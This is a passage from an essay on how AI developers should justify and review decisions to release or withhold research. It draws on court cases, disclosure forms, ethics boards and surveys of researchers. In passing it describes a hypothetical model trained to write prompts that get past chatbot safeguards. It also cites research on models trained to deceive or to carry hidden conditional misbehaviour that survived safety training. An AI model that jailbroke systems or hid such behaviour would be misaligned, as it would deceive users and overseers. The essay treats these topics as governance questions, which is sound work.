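The rule had a larger effect in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security decided to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Its stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after a judge asked for a fuller explanation, a new secretary added several policy reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider them and found the original explanation inadequate, because the department had not considered keeping the protection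 from deportation while ending other benefits, or how far people had come to rely on the programme.

Chief Justice Roberts gave practical reasons for insisting on the original explanation. Officials are easier to hold responsible for reasons they gave at the time, and the people affected can respond to them. Courts and opponents don't have to deal with reasons that keep changing. The public can also be more confident that a reason wasn't chosen merely because it was convenient in a lawsuit.

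Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule was meant to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, not to stop a cabinet secretary from explaining a policy. The objection has some force, since a reason can be sound even if someone thought of it late. But the majority did allow the department to use its new reasons if it made a new decision based on them and followed the procedures that requires. The same distinction would work for AI releases. A developer that finds a good reason after a launch can use it to justify keeping the model available, but should not present it as the reason for launching.

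The administration did not validly end DACA before it left office in January 2021, so here the demand for proper reasons changed what happened to people. In 1990 the law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott reported that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of the cases courts had sent back to agencies. In the rest, the agency mostly kept its position, as the Commission had in *Chenery*.

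An official can also give a false reason on time. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary said the census should ask about citizenship to help the Justice Department enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his department had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court called the stated reason contrived, and the government dropped the question. The published explanation looked reasonable by itself. The judges could tell it was contrived only because they had internal emails and memos, which outsiders almost never have for an AI release.

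These rules bind government agencies, so they don't apply to a company's decision to release a model. They probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic either when the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5, because Congress has exempted actions under the main export control law from this kind of review.

### Telling a working rationale from a post hoc one

The experience of trials, agencies and courts suggests four tests for a release rationale:

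- Someone wrote it before the decision. People who write after committing themselves tend to defend their choice, and a court can't tell a late reason from an invented one.
- It names a result that would have reversed the decision. Otherwise the developer can treat any result as support, like a researcher who picks the outcome after the trial.
- It records the options that the developer rejected, and why. The department lost the DACA case partly because it had overlooked an obvious alternative.
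- Someone who can still change the decision reads it. Economists who finish an analysis after their agency has chosen a rule have nobody left to persuade.

A developer can formally satisfy each of these tests and still cheat. It can name a result that it knows will never occur, or compare its plan only with absurd alternatives. It can choose a reader who has the power to refuse but never uses it. The tests are therefore better at exposing a weak rationale than at proving a strong one. A developer that passes all four could also make a bad decision, because the tests don't set a limit on acceptable danger.

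| Case | Written before the decision? | Names a result that would reverse it? | Records rejected options? | Read by someone able to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Partly: OpenAI set a condition in August for the November release | Only vaguely: partners' findings or misuse | Not in any detail | Only within OpenAI; partners could advise |
| Mythos Preview | Unclear: the card does not date the decision | No | General release, without an estimate of its harm | Only within Anthropic, as far as is known |
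| gpt-oss | Partly: reviewers saw a draft before release | OpenAI said it had set thresholds but did not share them | Rejected changes to the tests, but not other forms of release | OpenAI's leaders; outside reviewers could advise on methods |
| NeurIPS statements | Before acceptance, but usually after most of the research | No | Not required | Yes for acceptance, but not for posting online |
| Stanford's review | Yes, before funding | Not usually | Not required | Yes: the funder could hold back the grant |

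None of the five passes every test. Stanford's review does best on timing and on the power of the reader, and it produced some of the clearest evidence that researchers changed their plans. This fits the evidence from other fields. But Stanford's researchers were changing proposals, which is easier than holding back a finished model when a company may have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Stanford also reviewed mainly project designs, and only occasionally what researchers would release.

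Developers do worst at naming a result that would reverse their release decision. OpenAI came closest with gpt-oss, if its private thresholds were as firm as it said. A developer might avoid naming such a result publicly because attackers could learn what worries the company, or competitors could learn what its model can do. The developer would also lose the freedom to change its mind, and that loss is what makes the commitment informative.

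Mythos Preview does badly in the table even though Anthropic's stated reason closely matched the restriction it placed on the model. A developer can decide for good reasons and still leave little evidence that it did.

These judgements are not based on any controlled study of release rationales in AI. The researchers who examined GPT-2, the NeurIPS statements and Stanford's review relied on documents, interviews and surveys, and did not assign some teams to write their reasons before seeing the results and others to write them afterwards. A funder with a few dozen AI projects could run that experiment fairly cheaply. It could ask a random half of the teams to state, before training a model, which test results would lead them to withhold the weights, and ask the others for their reasons only when they were ready to publish. It could then compare what the two groups released.

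## What should be written down, and who should review it?

Nobody has run that experiment, but several groups have designed forms, committees and risk grades for dual-use AI research. They mostly agree that researchers should record their reasons before they publish. They disagree about who should review those reasons and whether the reviewer should be able to block publication.

### A signed form for withholding research

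Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University sets out the most detailed procedure in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, from July 2026. It covers research on keeping AI systems safe and in line with what people want. Teams would normally publish such work in full, but could restrict sensitive parts of it. There are four levels of disclosure:

- **Level 0:** The team publishes its code, testing tools and overall results, and its data if the law allows.
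- **Level 1:** The team publishes this material with the dangerous parts removed, such as weights or working attacks, and logs the reason.
- **Level 2:** The team shares the sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, who try to repeat or break the results.
- **Level 3:** The team announces what it is holding back and why, and releases it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

Level 3 concerns timing while the others concern access, so a team could sensibly combine levels 2 and 3.

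A team that wants to restrict any part of its research needs a committee to complete and sign the five-part form. The committee includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the field. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company can use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it still needs a named outside reviewer when the research claims to reduce a catastrophic risk. If the research will help to justify deploying a system, a standing body has to make the decision and keep minutes.

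A missing answer on the form is a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee members sign a public log, so critics know whom to question. Critics can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee was not independent enough, or the date for reconsidering the restriction has passed. Navaie does not explain how the members vote, which matters because one member is the researcher whose work is under review.

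### The form filled in

In a hypothetical case, a university team trains a small model to write prompts that get past chatbots' safeguards. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model gets answers to 45 from popular hosted chatbots, while the best published method gets answers to 30. The team wants to publish a paper but is worried about releasing the model.

| Part of the form | The team's answer |
|---|---|
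| Who could misuse it, and how? | People who want help with fraud or hacking but cannot write such prompts themselves. They could run the model on a home computer. |
| How likely and how large is the harm? | Misuse is likely within weeks. The model adds 15 successes per 100 requests to what people can already achieve. Most would help with small frauds, and a few with malicious software. |
| Can the team reduce it? | Partly. It can remove working prompts from the paper, and give the chatbots' developers the model now so that they can improve their safeguards. |
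| Disclosure level | Level 1 for the paper. Level 2 for the model and the prompts. |
| When will the committee reconsider? | On 1 June 2027, or earlier if the model's success rate against the updated chatbots falls to 32 or below. In that case the team will publish the model. |

The last answer matters most because it gives a number and a date, so an outsider can tell whether the team reconsidered as promised. If the team had promised to reconsider "when the risk is lower", it could have postponed the decision indefinitely.

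But the form has no place to record what honest people would lose from the restriction. Hundreds of small companies build products on these chatbots and would like to test them with the model, and the committee could approve the restriction without considering those companies. The form also doesn't require the team to list the options it rejected, such as publishing a weaker version of the model, though both items would be easy to add.

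### What the pilot study found

Navaie argues, in part, that outsiders rarely check alignment research. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten papers, looking for any independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break the central claim. None cited one. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is 0% to 27.8%, so as many as a quarter of such papers could have had outside checks. Navaie coded the papers alone, but a study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way.

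The finding is plausible, but it is about whether anyone checked the research, not whether anyone reviewed its release. Timing may also explain some of it, since a new paper can hardly cite a replication that other teams will attempt only after reading it. The same pilot found that nine of the ten papers discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties. Their authors had not brought in anyone else, but they were willing to write about limitations, just as most NeurIPS authors had been willing to write something about social impact.

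### Judging the discussion separately from the danger

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) relies less on formal committees. It makes two recommendations to each of three groups:

- Researchers should report more about their work, and make a habit of discussing its possible consequences.
- Research leaders should review those consequences early, and praise people who point out risks.
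- Conferences and journals should judge how well authors discuss consequences, and set up a separate process to judge how dangerous the work is.

The separation in the last recommendation matters because if reviewers reject a paper for describing a danger candidly, later authors will keep quiet. Ordinary reviewers would grade the quality of the discussion, and a panel from several disciplines would assess the danger without relying only on the dangers the authors list. An author could get credit for admitting something alarming, even if the panel asked for part of the paper to stay private.

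Conferences tend to collect bland statements, so the Partnership on AI also suggests, sensibly, that authors concentrate on what their own work adds and cite other papers for the general dangers of the field. They would need only a sentence or two for a slight improvement in the accuracy of face recognition, but a proper discussion for a new technique. They would also report how much computing they used, so that reviewers could judge who could afford to copy the work. The Partnership acknowledges that authors might play down their contribution to avoid the extra writing.

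The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends that researchers publish their expected results, including the likely effects on society, before beginning a project. It also recommends keeping a record of papers that reviewers rejected as too risky, with each paper's subfield and its authors' institutions.

### Grading research by what it could do

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes a way to identify the projects that need the most attention, at least in research on deceptive AI. The idea comes from biosafety levels, which classify a germ by what it can do, regardless of what the scientist intends.

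An evaluator scores each project from 1 to 4 on five questions: how many ethical principles misuse would violate, how severe the harm would be, how hard it would be to reverse, how widespread it would be, and how vulnerable the people affected are. The project's level is its highest score. For example, Starace and colleagues gave scores of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2 to a study that trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. This puts the study at level 3, although its average score is 2.

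| Level | An example they graded | Main safeguards added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent that bluffs in the game Liar's Poker | Ethics approval and documentation |
| 2 | An agent that lies to other players in the game Werewolf | Restricted access to code; less technical detail in papers |
| 3 | The model that writes insecure code | Methods to detect and reduce the deception; outside review before publication |
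| 4 | A system that hides benefits for companies in amendments to real bills in the US Congress | Notice to a regulator, an outside security audit, and redacted or delayed publication |

Taking the highest score stops a team from averaging away one serious danger. But level 3 requires a team to develop a remedy alongside the danger, which would have been awkward for a study that Starace and colleagues put in that level. In that study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden, conditional misbehaviour and found that standard safety training did not remove it. The lack of a remedy was their main result, and other researchers needed to know about it.

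The authors chose and graded all eight published examples themselves, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They also graded their own work, a game character that misleads players mostly by saying true things. They wrote that its method "transfers directly to any persuasion context" and that nobody has demonstrated a defence. Their description of level 3 covers mechanisms that are directly transferable and scalable, but they put theirs in level 2 because the existing system depends heavily on its game. Level 2 may be right, but somebody else should make a decision this close.

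### Company ethics boards

A company could give such decisions to an ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares boards of employees with outside boards. Employees can more easily find out what is going on in the company, but managers can disband their board, and its members may suffer for giving unwelcome advice. An outside board can have a contract that makes its decisions binding, though the company could still ignore a decision and accept the penalty for breaking the contract. One compromise would let the company's directors overrule the board, but only with as large a majority as the board had.

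Schuett and colleagues identified only one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not on releases of AI models. They report that an internal committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but they don't say what the committee changed.

Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of the members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them first. A veto would not have helped the Axon board if the company could decide what to show it. A board that reviews releases therefore needs a rule that the company must submit them.

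The board also needs a rule for when it can't decide. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a very large majority or very high attendance may leave a board unable to act. A divided board then lets every release through if the company can proceed unless the board objects, or blocks every release if the company needs the board's approval.

### Six kinds of reviewer

The reviewers in earlier sections have different strengths, and none of them has everything a release decision needs.

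| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Secrecy | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Know the work best, but often not how people misuse it | None | Immediate | Nobody new learns the details | Can withhold their own work |
| Colleagues | Strong on the technology | Weak: same employer or field | Hours or days | Good | Usually none |
| Institutional committees | Depends on the members | Better with outside members | Days or weeks | Good if small | Whatever the institution gives them |
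| Funders | Can recruit experts | Fairly good, though they want successful projects | Weeks, before the work starts | Good | Can hold back money |
| Outside evaluators | Strong on testing | Limited by their need for access | Days to months | Often cannot publish what they saw | Usually none |
| Governments | May have secret knowledge of threats | Independent of the company, but not of politics | Weeks or months | Good, but they may hide their own reasons too | Strongest, if the law allows it |

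The people who know most about a model tend to be the least independent, and outside evaluators can usually only advise. The obvious remedy is to involve both. For example, a committee with the power to refuse release could be required to wait for an outside evaluator to test the model and give an opinion. If the committee overruled the evaluator, it would have to explain why in the log.

Adding reviewers makes a leak more likely. If each person who reads a dangerous paper has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five readers and about 26% with thirty. So it's better to have a few well-chosen reviewers than a large panel that represents everyone.

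### What researchers would accept

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat).

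That is more support than the ridicule of GPT-2's release might suggest, but the question was fairly mild. It described review as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Researchers could support that without wanting anyone to be able to stop them from publishing. People who knew more about AI safety were more likely to agree, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities.

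Among the same researchers, 84% thought authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Many of them would therefore accept, in principle, a rule that treats weights differently from papers.

They also rated how far they would trust organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and international research organisations scored above 2. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. Zhang and colleagues point out that the most trusted bodies play a relatively small part in developing and managing AI. These bodies also have little power to refuse a release, and the national security agencies that now test frontier models start with much less trust.

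A smaller exercise found less agreement. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which guests acted as a company's review panel. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley surveyed 20 researchers afterwards, as described in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* Some still favoured openness in almost all cases, some favoured review, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that any restrictions should follow a common standard, instead of each organisation inventing its own.

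### Objections to review

The most common complaint about review is delay. A researcher who waits two months for a committee may see someone else publish first. Leibowicz and colleagues accept that review may only postpone a result for months or years, and conclude that reviewers should plan how people will use that time. The committee should also have a deadline. Researchers who have to wait could use a dated hash of their paper to prove they had the result first, so they would lose less credit.

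Others expect people to fill in the forms without thinking, and the evidence from NeurIPS supports them. Navaie proposes auditing a random sample of papers, but does not claim this would solve the problem completely. If auditors examine 10% of papers, a team that publishes six careless ones has about a 47% chance of having at least one examined. Navaie would also have funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Both ideas would cost money, but they would make a false answer riskier than a blank one, and conferences could start with a very small sample.

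A good rationale might help criminals. The Partnership on AI worries that a list of possible misuses could become a "roadmap", and suggests showing reviewers the full list but removing parts of it before publication. Starace and colleagues admit that even a defensive analysis may reveal something exploitable. This risk is a good reason to keep separate versions for reviewers and the public, but not to write nothing. OpenAI's policy director took roughly this approach in 2019, when he described the misuses of GPT-2 to Connor Leahy in more detail than the company had published.

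Companies can also use safety as an excuse for secrecy. Navaie's public log would partly address this by requiring a company to name the people responsible and set a date for reconsidering its decision. But the four disclosure levels also cover trade secrets, while the form covers only misuse, so a company with both reasons could record only the safety reason, which is more respectable. Companies should therefore record any commercial reason separately in the log, so that an appeal committee can consider whether the safety reason is enough on its own.

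Review could easily favour well-connected researchers too. A famous laboratory can hire people to write its rationales and will probably get vetted access to other people's models more easily than a student at a little-known university, who may not get a reply. Navaie suggests shared testing tools, help with preparing materials, and free computing for people who check others' work. The Montreal institute's record of rejections would also help, by showing whether reviewers turned down some institutions more often than others. The Partnership adds that authors who are not native English speakers may struggle to explain subtle ethical points, so reviewers should not mistake fluent writing for careful thought.

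### Free speech and model weights

In the United States, a law requiring developers to get a licence before publishing weights could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the output of AI models is speech, not conduct. That argument could succeed without settling whether the weights are speech, since no human can understand them by reading them.

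In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must either approve a film quickly or go to court and prove that the Constitution does not protect it. A licensing scheme for model weights that followed this ruling would need a short deadline and a quick appeal to a judge, and the government would have to prove the danger. The government could still require developers to hand over their test results, but it could not block a release merely because the developer had written a poor rationale.

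These protections would be useful even if a court decided that weights were not speech. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, points out that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk. An official who could refuse a licence without giving reasons could use that power against a company whose opinions the administration disliked.

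First Amendment objections apply to government licensing, not to review in general, because the amendment does not stop a private funder, a company's own board or a privately run conference from refusing a release.

### Writing with a lawsuit in mind

People who sue a developer over harm from one of its models could also use the warnings in a candid rationale as evidence, to argue that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

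Company lawyers therefore have a reason to discourage frank writing. Suppose a safety researcher writes that a release has a 2% chance of helping someone to kill thousands of people. A reviewer badly needs that estimate, but a lawyer would want to delete it. The researcher may learn to write "we continue to monitor potential risks" instead, which is safe in court but doesn't help anyone judge the risk. The Partnership on AI foresaw a milder form of this problem, in which authors hide dangers because they fear a conference will reject their paper.

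Keeping the rationale private is only a partial solution, because a court can order a company to produce internal documents. American hospitals face a similar difficulty when they investigate their own mistakes. Under a 2005 law, they can send analyses of errors to specialist safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't use those analyses as evidence, though they can still use the original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's frank opinions but not its test results or its record of what it released.

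With that protection in place, people harmed by a model might lose the best proof that its developer knew about the danger. Congress could protect only assessments that a developer showed to an outside reviewer before the release, which would give developers a reason to be honest early.

A written record can also help a developer in court. A company that can show it identified a risk, tested for it and added safeguards is in a better position than one with no evidence that it considered the risk. A company has the strongest incentive to write defensively when it went ahead without doing much about the risk.

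### Which releases need review?

Fully reviewing every paper would be impractical. If three people had each spent four hours on every one of the 9,122 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2021, the work would have taken about 109,000 hours, or about 55 years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing only the 265 papers that reviewers flagged would have taken about 3,200 hours, which is still a lot for volunteers.

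The Partnership on AI lists features that might put research in a higher risk category, including a major advance in a contentious field and a technique that makes some activity vastly easier to do at scale. Another is the ability to imitate people, which would cover almost every chatbot. A narrower test would be whether a release could plausibly contribute to serious harm and whether it adds much to what people can already do. A paper that meets both conditions needs a proper rationale, but most papers meet neither.

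The thoroughness of the review should then depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. Khawam (2026) emphasises in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Those releases need the strictest review beforehand. For a hosted model, a shorter review may be enough if the developer watches for misuse and can switch the model off. The exception is a model that can do great damage within hours, because the developer may not notice the misuse in time.

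It would be better to ask authors factual questions than to let them decide for themselves whether their work is risky enough to count, as they do on the NeurIPS checklist. They could be asked whether they will publish weights, whether the model scores above a stated level on a named hacking or biology test, and whether they have found an attack that works on a system people are using. Authors can lie about these things too, but an auditor can catch them.

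### Who should have to explain?

Navaie's form covers only decisions to withhold research. That is reasonable for most research, but not for a model that could help someone attack a hospital, because a developer could publish the weights without writing anything about the danger. MIRI's policy of justifying publication has the opposite fault, since harmless research can stay unpublished because nobody gets round to releasing it.

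In the few serious cases, developers should have to explain their decision, whether they release the research or withhold it. They can use the same form, with a line added for what honest users gain or lose. If the evidence is too weak to decide, the developer should hold back anything it could not later withdraw, and give defenders access in the meantime.

Restrictions also need an expiry or review date. A restriction on a paper or code could lapse on the date in the log unless the committee renewed it and gave new reasons. Automatic lapse would be too dangerous for weights, because they would be released if the committee forgot to meet. For weights, the committee should have to meet on that date, and its members should have to sign the log again if they decide to keep the weights private.
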